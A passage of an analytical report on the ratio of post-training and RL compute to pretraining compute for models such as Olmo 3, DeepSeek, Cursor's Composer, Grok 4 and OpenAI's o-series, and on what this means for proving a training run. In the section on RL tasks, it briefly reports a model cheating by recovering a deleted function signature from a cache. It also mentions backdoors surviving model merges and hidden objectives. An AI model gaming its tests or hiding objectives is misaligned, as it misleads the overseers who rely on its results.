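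| Model | What the numerator covers | Unit | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EngGPT2 | Post-training | Operations | 0.6% | 158 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Post-training | Operations, estimated | 1.2–2.9% | 35–85 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RL | GPU-hours | 3.75% | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Post-training | Not stated | Over 10% | Under 11 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Post-training | GPU-hours, recorded | 10.4% | 10.6 |
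| LongCat-Flash-Thinking | RL | Not stated | Nearly 20% | About 6 |
| Beam | Main RL campaign | GPU-hours | 220% | 1.5 |

### What the reports leave out

Most published figures cover only the runs that led to the released model. Morrison and colleagues counted all the compute used for the Olmo 3 family and found that 82% of its 8.3 million GPU-hours went to development, including experiments and failed runs. Development made up 68.5% of the GPU-hours for pretraining and more than 91% for every stage of post-training. Including it therefore raises r for the whole family from 10% to 27% and lowers S from 10.7 to 4.7.

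The 10% figure is better for estimating how much compute a proof requires, because an abandoned run contributes nothing to the final weights. The 27% figure is useful for estimating what share of its compute a laboratory devotes to post-training.

Specialist models are harder to leave out, because the final model learns from them. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained specialists in six domains with large-scale RL and used them to write training data for the final model. For V4, it trained more than ten teachers, each with its own fine-tuning and RL. The final model then generated its own text and learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each token. Meituan trained separate experts for science and mathematics, coding, and agentic tasks, and merged them into one model.

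Suppose the final distillation takes 2% of pretraining compute and each of ten specialists takes another 2%. Counting only the distillation gives an r of 2% and an S of 51, while including the specialists gives an r of 22% and an S of 5.5. None of these developers publishes the breakdown needed to do this calculation for a real model.

A prover could skip the specialists' training in all three cases, but what it would have to take as given depends on the method. With V3.2's method, it could commit to the text the specialists wrote, as with any other dataset. With V4's method, it would need the teachers' probabilities for more than 100,000 possible tokens at every position. DeepSeek found these too large to store, even on disk, so it saved each teacher's last internal state and recalculated the probabilities from it. A prover could commit to those states or prove the teachers' forward passes.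 With Meituan's method, the final weights come directly from the experts' weights. Proving the merge is easy, but a valid proof doesn't rule out that a backdoor in one expert carried over to the merged model.

Generating synthetic data can take more compute than everything else in post-training. The Olmo team spent about 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's AMD processors generating data for fine-tuning and preference training and filtering problems for RL. Morrison and colleagues warn that these hours aren't comparable with those on the Nvidia GPUs used for training, so energy is a better measure, though a rough one. By their figures, generating the data took about 2.0 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than all the final training runs combined. Measured in energy, including the data raises r for the family from 8% to 121% and lowers S from 13 to 1.8.

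A developer may be unable to prove to a verifier where its data came from. The Olmo team had GPT-4.1 rewrite some of its chat examples, and only OpenAI has the weights needed to prove that step. Some of the preference data came from Qwen 3, whose weights are public, so the team could in principle prove that Qwen 3 generated it, but not how Qwen 3 was trained.

The tests and tools used in RL mostly run on CPUs, so GPU-hours leave out most of this work. The Olmo team ran its code tests on Amazon's cloud service, and a single cluster of DeepSeek's sandbox platform runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. There is no good way to add this work to r. DeepSeek's platform logs every command and its result, and a prover that took the environments as given would commit to that log.

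### Who publishes these figures

Most of the ratios in the table come from companies that release their model weights or from a nonprofit, and several are for models from 2025. None comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, though OpenAI published the compute for InstructGPT in 2022. Closed developers tend to make shorter public statements, as Cursor has about its Composer models.

The published percentages may be higher than is typical for open models, because a developer with an ordinary ratio has less reason to mention it. Meituan presents its 20% as evidence of a "massive RL investment", and DeepSeek mentions its 10% while arguing that open models lag because their developers spend too little on post-training. DeepSeek's argument implies that closed laboratories spend more, but DeepSeek gives no figures for them.

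A better reason to expect higher ratios at the largest laboratories is that smaller developers can do less RL by training on the outputs of a stronger model, as the Olmo team did with Qwen 3. A laboratory that already has the strongest model can't do this. But its pretraining is also larger, so more RL doesn't necessarily mean a higher r.

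## What developers say about their post-training compute

Some developers state a ratio or hint at one without publishing the accounts behind it. Cursor is the most specific. It makes a coding tool and trains its own models for it, the Composer series. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, bought the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). Between February and May 2026, Cursor made three comparisons of its own training compute with that of its base models, and its share rose with each one.

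Composer 1.5 came first, in February. Cursor scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the pretrained model it had used for Composer 1, and post-training compute then exceeded pretraining compute, according to Digital Applied's *Cursor Composer 1.5* (2026). That puts r above 100% and S below 2, but doesn't give an upper limit on r. It isn't clear what rose 20 times. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's post, refers to scaling RL, while TestingCatalog's *Cursor launches Composer 1.5 with upgrades for complex tasks* (2026) refers to 20 times more RL steps. Steps take more compute when rollouts get longer, and Composer 1.5 had learned to reason before answering, so compute may have risen more than 20 times. If compute rose exactly 20 times and only just passed pretraining, Composer 1's RL took about 5% of pretraining compute, and S fell from about 21 to about 2 in one update.

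Cursor released Composer 2 in March without mentioning that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. After users worked this out, Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed it and said that roughly a quarter of the compute in the final model came from the base, as Tessl reported. That gives an r of about 300% and an S of 1.33. The imprecision matters little, because S is 1.25 if the base's share was 20% and 1.43 if it was 30%.

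Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, described the work on top of Kimi as continued pretraining and high-compute RL, "a 4x scale-up". This may mean that the total compute was four times the base's, as Robinson claimed. It could also mean four times as much RL as in Composer 1.5, which would not show how the total compares with the base.

Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, built from the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor's *Composer* page attributes 85% of the model's compute to "additional training and RL", which gives an r of 567% and an S of 1.18. A chart on the page divides the total among Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5 and Cursor, with shares of 7.5%, 7.5% and 85% according to Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*.

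Cursor had a reason to stress its own contribution, since people were accusing it of putting its name on another company's model. Moonshot's public reply, which Willison (2026) reproduces, confirms that Cursor did continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training" on Kimi K2.5 under a commercial agreement. The reply gives no compute figures, and Moonshot also had a reason to describe Cursor's work favorably because it was congratulating a business partner.

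### Checking the 85%

The size of the Kimi models is public, so the 85% can be converted into FLOP. *Kimi K2 Technical Report* describes a very sparse model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and that Moonshot pretrained on 15.5 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If this is 7.5% of the total, the total is about 4 × 10^25 FLOP and Cursor's part is about 3.4 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5's share is equal to K2's, which implies that Moonshot produced K2.5 by training K2 on roughly another 15.5 trillion tokens.

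Cursor's part would be about 100 times the compute used to pretrain GPT-3, and about 6,000 times all the post-training compute that OpenAI listed for InstructGPT. Proving it with a thousandfold overhead would take 3.4 × 10^28 operations.

An outside estimate of Composer 2.5's compute budget is higher. elie (2026), in *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute*, equated it with training a model with 200 billion active parameters on about 56 trillion tokens, or 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The higher estimate raises the amount to prove by two thirds but doesn't change S, as long as the 85% is right.

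On either estimate, the model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, while its base model is below it, at about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's training alone exceeds the threshold, so a stage proof would be enough to show that the model does too.

If "the base" meant both Kimi models, Robinson's figure for Composer 2 gives a total of about 2.4 × 10^25, of which 1.8 × 10^25 was Cursor's. Cursor's own compute therefore rose by a factor of about 1.9 from Composer 2 to 2.5. But the number of synthetic tasks rose by a factor of 25, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, so the number of tasks is a poor guide to compute. It is unclear whether the 85% includes any of Composer 2's training.

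The number of tokens is harder to believe. At 8N operations per token, 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP covers about 130 trillion tokens of RL, more than eight times Kimi K2's pretraining data. Composer's rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and attention at that length adds a lot of operations. But even if each token took five times as many operations, the same compute would cover 27 trillion tokens, or more than 130 million rollouts of 200,000 tokens each. According to *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice in Composer 2's RL, so a similar run would have needed millions of different tasks.

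That may be feasible for a company with access to Colossus 2, xAI's supercomputer, where Elon Musk said part of the training took place. But it may also be a sign that the 85% isn't a count of operations. Cursor doesn't give a unit for the figure. For the Kimi models, it probably multiplied parameters by tokens, since it had no obvious way to know Moonshot's GPU-hours. For its own training, it could have multiplied GPU-hours by the chips' speed, without allowing for the time wasted during RL.

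The table shows how much this could matter, using Denain and Wu's utilisation assumptions and treating all of Cursor's training as RL.

| What the 85% measures | r in operations | S |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5.7 | 1.18 |
| GPU-hours, with RL at half of pretraining's utilisation | 2.8 | 1.35 |
| GPU-hours, with RL at 0.055 and pretraining at 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| GPU-hours, with RL at 0.05 and pretraining at 0.35 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

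Differences in hardware make comparisons in GPU-hours even less exact. Cursor trained Composer 2 on Nvidia's B300 chips, using four-bit numbers for much of the forward pass and eight-bit for the backward pass. Such a chip performs far more operations in an hour than the older chips available when Moonshot trained Kimi K2.

Still, S is about 2 or less in every row. The base model would account for most of the operations only if Cursor overstated its own compute by a factor of more than 5.7.

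### How much of it is reinforcement learning

"Additional training" covers more than RL. For Composer 2, Cursor first continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining on a large collection of mostly code. It used most of that stage's compute on sequences of 32,000 tokens, then ran a shorter phase at 256,000 tokens, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks, and finally RL. *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes continued pretraining and RL at length but doesn't give each one's share of the compute. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5, and Cursor's launch post describes the optimiser it used for continued pretraining.

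If continued pretraining counts as pretraining, r falls. If it took half of Cursor's compute, fine-tuning and RL would make up 42.5% of the total, and S would be 2.35. If it took a tenth, S would be 1.31.

The lower figure looks much more likely. A tenth of 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP would cover about 18 trillion tokens of continued pretraining, more than Kimi K2 was originally pretrained on. Half would cover nearly 90 trillion, and it is hard to see where Cursor would have found that much useful code. So if the 85% is roughly right, most of that compute probably went to RL.

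The label makes no difference to many verifiers. Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so a verifier could accept them as the starting point, and the proof would then have to cover everything Cursor did afterwards, giving an S of 1.18. The higher values of S apply only if the verifier also accepts a checkpoint that Cursor produced itself, which defeats much of the purpose of checking Cursor's work.

### What a proof of Composer's training would involve

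Composer 2's training would be hard to prove for reasons besides its size. RL updated all of the model's weights, so proof systems such as VeriLoRA that depend on training only a small add-on wouldn't apply. The weights could also change in the middle of a rollout, as in Beam's training.

Cursor found that a faster, approximate form of division in its four-bit calculations made training diverge after roughly a hundred RL steps, though the same shortcut caused no trouble in the eight-bit ones. This is a concern for proof systems that convert the model to fixed-point numbers, because in this run a small change in arithmetic could make training fail.

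Cursor hired another company, Fireworks AI, to generate the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, and sent it the updated weights after every training step. To prove the rollouts, Cursor would need Fireworks to record enough information to reproduce them, including the random numbers and the exact weights used for each token.

Cursor also didn't settle the whole recipe in advance. Its researchers watched the model during RL and sometimes added new rewards when it developed unwanted behaviors, such as leaving long chains of thought in code comments. A developer that works this way could commit to each new reward when introducing it, but the verifier would then be checking a recipe written partly in response to the results. A regulator worried about hidden objectives would have most reason to examine those later changes.

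For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a method that corrects individual mistakes within a long rollout. For instance, if the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system inserts a reminder of the available tools just before the mistake and runs the model again. It then trains the model to match the resulting probabilities without the reminder. The prover would have to commit to the reminders and prove the extra passes, so these corrections need somewhat more proving work than the usual count of 8N.

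### Why Composer is unusual

Cursor's ratio is so high partly because Moonshot did the pretraining, so Cursor could spend its whole training budget on the training that followed. The base model was also modest by the standards of the largest laboratories. If the base had taken ten times as much compute and the post-training had stayed the same, r would be 57% and S would be 2.8.

Because Composer is built on Moonshot's base model, Cursor also couldn't produce a whole-run proof without Moonshot's data and records. For Composer, S therefore compares a proof that Cursor could in principle attempt with one that it couldn't produce on its own. The old argument for proving only the later stages, that they are a small part of the work, fails here because a stage proof would cover nearly six times as much computation as a proof of everything Moonshot did.

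Coding also suits RL unusually well because a program can test the result. Cursor can create tasks by having an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then asking the model to rebuild it and scoring the attempt with the original tests. The model sometimes cheated, once by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache, so even these tasks need monitoring. A company that wants a general assistant has to train on many subjects where answers are harder to check, and may run out of useful RL sooner.

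Training can also continue after release. Cursor uses people's reactions to Composer as rewards and ships an improved checkpoint several times a day. Cursor reported that, with Composer 1.5, this made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely. Each new checkpoint makes the existing proof out of date. A recursive system like Kaizen could extend the old proof instead of starting again, but it would have to prove updates as quickly as training produces them. At a thousandfold overhead, hardware as fast as the training cluster would need almost three years to prove one day of updates.

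Cursor doesn't intend to keep building on another developer's base model. In May 2026, it announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with xAI, using ten times as much total compute. In his talk *Recursive Model Improvement*, Robinson (2026) said the company wanted to control every part of training and make a more general model, while "pushing RL as far as we can". He listed many uses of compute, from pretraining to generating tasks and judging results, but didn't say what share went to each.

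Ten times Composer 2.5's total would be about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. S would still be 1.18 if Cursor kept the same proportions, and 2 if it spent half on pretraining, as in one of elie's scenarios. If it spent only as much after pretraining as it did on Composer 2.5 and put the rest into pretraining, S would be about 12. The announcement is consistent with all three, so the trend across the Composer models is weak evidence about the successor.

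### xAI's claims for Grok 4

xAI pretrains its own models, so its statements would be better evidence about the largest laboratories if they were more precise. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the launch post from July 2025, describes using a cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run RL "at pretraining scale". The obvious reading is that RL took as much compute as pretraining, which gives an S of 2.

But xAI may have meant the size of the cluster. If RL used as many GPUs as pretraining for a quarter of the time, r would be 25% in GPU-hours and S would be 5. Even if the GPU-hours were equal, S measured in operations could be anywhere from 1.75 to 8 under Denain and Wu's ranges.

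xAI also claimed a tenfold increase in RL compute, but the comparison keeps changing. Its post refers to more than ten times the compute "used previously". The Information reported the baseline as Grok 3. At the launch, in a rough machine transcript from Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), a presenter compared it with every other model available. That last version can only have been a guess, since xAI's competitors didn't publish their RL compute.

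Suppose Grok 4 used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, and its RL and pretraining used equal compute. If the two models had similar pretraining compute, Grok 3's RL took about 10% as much compute as its pretraining, and S would have dropped from 11 to 2 in one generation.

Musk's account doesn't fit with this. R&D World quotes him saying that Grok 4 had 100 times more training than Grok 2, with a tenfold increase at each generation. At the same event, xAI researcher Tony Wu attributed the step from Grok 3 to Grok 4 to reasoning and RL. If total training rose tenfold and pretraining stayed the same, RL must have used about nine times as much compute as pretraining, far more than "pretraining scale" implies. Musk was probably multiplying a tenfold increase in pretraining by a later tenfold increase in RL, which doesn't give a hundredfold increase in the total.

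According to the launch post, new infrastructure and algorithms also made training six times more compute-efficient. If xAI included that gain in its tenfold figure, the number of operations actually performed, which is all a prover would have to cover, rose by less than a factor of two. Nothing in the post suggests that xAI did this, but developers sometimes describe efficiency gains as extra compute.

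xAI's chart doesn't settle any of this. It plots the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, against RL compute, but puts no figures on the compute axis. At the launch, a presenter said that the score without tools rose from single digits to about a quarter of the questions. This supports the claim that more RL improved the model, but the same curve could describe a run with 5% of pretraining compute or one with 100%. Epoch AI had to assume how far xAI had scaled up training in order to estimate Grok 4's total.

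xAI's later announcements are vaguer still. In a 2026 post, Musk wrote that a Grok base model with 1.5 trillion parameters had finished training, that fine-tuning was under way and that RL would start in a few days. Grok 4.5 followed in July, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that xAI had trained it alongside Cursor. For Grok 4.6, a month later, the company credited part of the improvement to a longer initial training run on AI-generated reasoning data, with fine-tuning and RL afterwards, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A longer initial run lowers r unless RL grows by at least the same proportion. Cursor called Grok 4.6 an early look at what the two companies could build together, which leaves it unclear whether this was the successor they had announced in May.

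### OpenAI from o1 to o3

OpenAI's best-known statement is also about growth. When it released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased RL training compute by another order of magnitude. People have generally taken this to mean ten times as much as for its predecessor, o1. Without a figure for o1, we can infer very little about the share. If the base model stayed the same size and o1's RL took 1% of pretraining compute, S fell from 101 to 11. If it took 10%, S fell from 11 to 2.

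Dan Roberts, a researcher at OpenAI, went further in a talk the following month and described a future in which RL takes far more compute than pretraining. He was describing a research direction and gave no date or ratio. The talk suggests that people inside OpenAI didn't regard RL as a small finishing step, even though it still was one at the time.

RL compute can't keep growing tenfold for long without overtaking pretraining compute. If r was 1% before o3's tenfold increase, two more such increases after o3 would take it to 1,000%, unless pretraining grew as well. This is a reason to expect that the share will rise quickly at first, and that the laboratory will then either slow the growth of RL or enlarge the base model.

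### How much weight the statements can bear

| Model | What the developer claimed | r | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | Post-training exceeded pretraining | Over 100% | Under 2 |
| Composer 2 | About a quarter of compute came from the base | About 300% | 1.33 |
| Composer 2.5 | 85% went into additional training and RL | 567% | 1.18 |
| Grok 4 | RL "at pretraining scale" | 100%, if this means total compute | 2 |
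| o3 | Ten times as much RL compute as o1 | Unknown | Unknown |

All of these companies were promoting a product, and in 2025 and 2026 a large RL run was something to boast about. None of them published enough for an outsider to reproduce the figure. The Composer claims still deserve more weight than the others because they are specific and because readers can use the size of the Kimi models to work out what they imply. They are good evidence that a developer can use more compute after pretraining than went into the base model, but weak evidence about companies that do their own pretraining. Grok 4 is the only model in the table that could provide better evidence about those companies, but the phrase describing its compute has at least two meanings.

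Regulation could instead lead developers to understate their post-training compute. A developer whose post-training would take a model over a compute threshold has a reason to count it narrowly, for example by leaving out rollouts or the training of specialist models. Cursor's figures imply that its own training alone used more than three times the EU threshold. A company would have no reason to invent such a high figure for regulators, though Cursor may well have been thinking only of customers.

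## Estimates by outside analysts

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the compute behind their models, so outside analysts have to estimate it. If they know a model's size and how many tokens it was trained on, or how many chip-hours a run took, they can calculate the number of operations from these figures. Otherwise they work backwards from what the company spends or charges.

These methods work better for pretraining than for RL. An analyst can guess the number of pretraining tokens from a model's size but has no comparable rule for how many rollouts a laboratory generates, and RL utilisation is very uncertain. Most estimates of r for closed models therefore rely on comparisons with open models and on growth rates that companies mention.

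### Checking an estimate against DeepSeek's figures

Outside estimates for DeepSeek-R1 can be checked against the developer's own GPU-hours. According to The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever*, Epoch AI used an estimate of about 6 × 10^23 FLOP for R1's reasoning training, at a cost of roughly $1 million.

DeepSeek reported 147,000 GPU-hours for R1, R1-Zero and the fine-tuning data together. Even at full 16-bit speed, the chips would perform only about 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. At Denain and Wu's 5–20% utilisation for RL, the total would be between 0.26 and 1.0 × 10^23, so the estimate looks 6 to 23 times too high. Eight-bit arithmetic would narrow the gap but not close it. The estimated cost was also too high, since 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each come to about $300,000.

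In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy writers, Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's RL used a fifth as much compute as its base model's pretraining, which gives an S of 6. Khatri and colleagues derived a figure of 3.75% from GPU-hours, which gives an S of 28. Epoch AI had more information about R1-Zero than it has about any closed model, but its estimate of r was still about five times too high.

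### The forecast that RL would catch up

According to The Decoder, Epoch AI analyst Josh You estimated in May 2025 that RL compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and could catch up with the total training compute of leading models as soon as 2026. After that, its growth would slow to about fourfold a year, like that of training compute in general.

Josh You started from a typical reasoning phase of 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. The estimate for R1 was near the top of that range. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra was at the bottom, with 140,000 GPU-hours that Epoch AI converted to about 10^23 FLOP, implying 20% utilisation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that major progress required spending around $1 million. At $2 per GPU-hour and 12.5% utilisation, that buys about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, also within the range. The growth rate relied heavily on OpenAI's statement that o3,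 four months after o1's release, used ten times as much RL compute as o1.

The largest training runs, such as Grok 3, exceeded 10^26 FLOP. RL compute had to grow 100- to 1,000-fold just to reach 10^26. If the largest runs also grow fourfold each year, RL would catch up in 7 to 20 months, between December 2025 and January 2027, or somewhat later for runs well above 10^26. If RL started from a tenth of the assumed compute, as the R1 figures suggest it might have, it would catch up three and a half to seven months later.

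The forecast was right that RL would stop being a small part of training, but it probably overestimated how quickly this would happen. The largest amount of compute implied by any developer's figures is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Cursor's 85% for Composer 2.5 in May 2026. If that figure is right and nearly all of the compute was RL, the largest known RL run after one year was 34 to 340 times the size of You's typical phase. That is a tenfold increase every five to eight months, but the run still used no more than about a third of Grok 3's total compute. Beam and Composer both passed an r of 100% by their developers' figures, but only relative to their own base models, which were smaller than the runs You had in mind.

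The predicted slowdown is easier to defend. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* later estimated that OpenAI's spending was growing threefold a year. If RL took half of a company's training compute and then grew tenfold in four months, the company would need 5.5 times as much training compute, even with no growth in pretraining.

### GPT-5 and the smaller base model

A developer can also raise r by using less compute for pretraining. Epoch AI argues in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI did this with GPT-5. GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, was a very large model with a conventional balance of compute between pretraining and post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model and got better results with less total training compute.

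The article illustrates this with round numbers. Most language models before September 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, so a GPT-4.5-like model might take $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could give the same performance on a base model that took only $20 million to pretrain. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute rises from 1% to 10%, and S drops from 101 to 11 because the whole-run proof has less computation to cover while the stage proof has the same amount as before.

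These dollar figures are illustrative, and Epoch AI says the tenfold reduction is estimated from limited data and varies by benchmark. OpenAI probably spent more than $2 million on GPT-5's post-training, since the article also says the company scaled post-training as far as it could.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to do the same amount of post-training on a larger base model. RL on a large model needs more compute for every experiment, good tasks take a long time to collect, and Anthropic was ahead in coding. This explanation is plausible but hard to test from outside. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, which could have been reason enough to use one, though the article mentions this only in a footnote.

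Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that GPT-4.5 scored 137 and o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index, which is built from many tests, although GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140. A model can therefore improve a lot without better pretraining, but the scores don't show how much compute the improvement took.

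AJ Kourabi and Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, write in *RL Environments and RL for Science* (2026) that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of progress. They don't give their evidence. Epoch AI also guessed that o1 came from GPT-4o, but said this was uncertain.

If they are right, pretraining compute stayed about the same while RL grew, so r rose as fast as RL did. Epoch AI put o1's reasoning training at probably less than 10% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. A tenfold increase for o3 would then put its r at up to 100%, and GPT-5's could be higher. However, Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI feeds data from its RL projects back into mid-training, so three models with the same original base could have had different amounts of next-token training. Counting that training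 as pretraining would lower r.

OpenAI could also use one pretraining proof for all models that share a base. If three such models each have an r of 10%, proving each whole run separately would take 11 times as much work as proving only the three post-training stages. Proving the base once would reduce this to 4.3 times as much.

Epoch AI expected the next generation to reverse the trend, with GPT-6 probably using more training compute than GPT-4.5. In November 2026, OpenAI published a history of its pretraining loss, which measures how well a base model predicts text. The evaluation group METR estimates that the loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital. This fits with Kourabi and Patel's remark that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining. But better methods can lower the loss as well as more compute can, so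 the faster fall doesn't show whether r has gone down.

### Whether poor returns will limit RL

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that RL is a good use of so much compute because the model gets so little information from it. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), he argues that a model in pretraining learns up to about 16 bits from each token at the start and perhaps 3 bits for most of the run. In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model has to generate a whole rollout to learn at most one bit, and it learns the full bit only if it was equally likely to pass or fail.

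Reinforcement learning (RL) provides at most 0.0001 bits of information per token for reasoning chains of 10,000 tokens. For agentic tasks of a million tokens, it provides a hundred times less, so pretraining offers on the order of a million times more information for the same compute. Ord expects RL to keep producing deep skill in the areas it targets, but less of the general improvement that pretraining brought.

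Ord adds caveats that considerably weaken the argument. The figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and partial credit can provide more than one bit per rollout. Some bits are also more useful than others, since knowing whether a program works is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a stranger's comment. If every bit were equally valuable, developers would have had no reason to scale RL, but scaling it clearly worked.

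Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes another of Ord's arguments before replying to it. The argument uses two charts that OpenAI published with o1, showing scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students. The score rose from about 33% to 66% with 100 times more RL compute, and from about 20% to 80% with 100 times more compute spent on answering (inference). Ord takes the slope for RL to be half that for inference, and concludes that RL would need 10,000 times more compute to produce the same gain as 100 times more inference.

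Epoch AI replies that the data are thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, and the slopes come from a handful of points. The factor of 10,000 is also very sensitive to rounding, and falls to about 4,300 if the slope from the scores just given isn't rounded to a half. Epoch AI also points to a newer RL method with more than twice the slope of GRPO, though at much smaller scales. Doubling the slope in Ord's calculation would cut the 10,000 to 100 and put RL level with inference.

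Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs, which have to be generated again with every use. Epoch AI agrees, but notes that the price of a given capability falls quickly. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell to about a third.

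The exchange does not compare RL with pretraining, which is the comparison that matters most for r. If each tripling of pretraining compute improves a model by one fixed amount, and each tripling of post-training compute by another, the best r for a given budget is the post-training gain divided by the pretraining gain. Epoch AI said in 2025 that tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. If that stays true at larger scales, the best r is at least 100% and S is 2 or less. If tripling post-training were only half as useful, the best r would be 50% and S would be 3. Tripling post-training would have to be a hundredth as useful as tripling pretraining for poor returns to bring r back to 1%, and nothing in Ord's argument supports a figure that low.

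### Research compute outside the final run

Everything so far concerns the final training run, which uses only a small part of a laboratory's research compute. Denain and Wu compared the compute used for final training runs with total research compute at three companies.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
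| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese developers, come from documents for their stock-market listings, while those for OpenAI come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting estimates of each model's FLOP to GPU-hours and then to dollars, assuming $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. They counted models released up to one quarter after the spending period, because companies pay for the compute before they release the model.

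MiniMax's higher share depends a lot on its Hailuo video models. Without them, it drops to about 12% (90% interval: 6.4% to 23.5%), though the total still includes the cost of video research. Measured GPU-hours for the Olmo 3 family show that final runs took 18% of its compute. This makes the estimates for the three companies believable, even if each could be off by a factor of two.

The shares are of spending. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so final runs probably make up a larger share of operations than of spending. The shares also combine pretraining and post-training, so they don't provide a value for r.

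A whole-run proof would still leave about 77% to 90% of these companies' research spending unproved. If final runs take 10% of spending, and pretraining and fine-tuning cost the same, a whole-run proof covers that 10% and a proof of only the fine-tuning stage covers 5%. Most of the unproved spending doesn't matter to someone checking a particular model, but spending on synthetic data does. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget for Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case. Epoch AI's totals for training compute leave this work out. A regulator who wants to know how much compute a company controls, or whether it is training a model in secret, would learn little from a proof about one released model.

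### Compute across a whole company

In a SemiAnalysis chart, pretraining falls from 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The later quarters are estimates, and the chart covers the companies' compute rather than that of individual models. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3 and now directs Trillium Labs, took the chart from a news site and showed it in a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026).

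Dividing the post-training share by the pre-training share gives a ratio of 7.5% in early 2024 and 786% in late 2026. Using 786% as r would give an S of 1.13, but that figure includes experiments and abandoned runs, and a laboratory may do many rounds of post-training on one base model. For Olmo 3, including development compute raised r by a factor of 2.7. Dividing 786% by the same factor gives an r of about 290% and an S of 1.3.

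The early figures suggest a larger correction. If a typical model in early 2024 had an r of 1%, the company-wide ratio was then about 7.5 times the ratio for a single model. If the same gap exists today, r is about 105% and S is just under 2. Both corrections are rough because Olmo is a much smaller project and the gap may have changed. But even after the larger correction, the chart would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 for the typical r at these companies to still be 1%.

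Lambert gives several reasons why RL at leading laboratories takes more compute than small experiments suggest, and these reasons affect a proof in different ways. OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' reasoning at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored. A proof can leave out this monitoring unless the monitoring affects the rewards or which rollouts the developer keeps. Language models that grade answers affect the rewards, so a full proof of RL would have to include them.

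Tasks also take much longer. In one day of a Microsoft AI training run, the median software engineering rollout took 93 minutes and 249 turns, compared with 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics and science. Part of that time is spent waiting for programs to run, and a proof can leave that part out.

Lambert concludes that complete post-training at the frontier is "rapidly becoming less accessible", much as pretraining was at the start of 2023, though funding could solve this. Few groups outside the large laboratories can now afford the training, let alone a proof that multiplies its compute by a thousand. Researchers who design proofs will probably have to keep testing them on much smaller runs.

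### Anthropic's correction

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high (Kaplan, 2026). Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the 10^26 FLOP limit includes RL.

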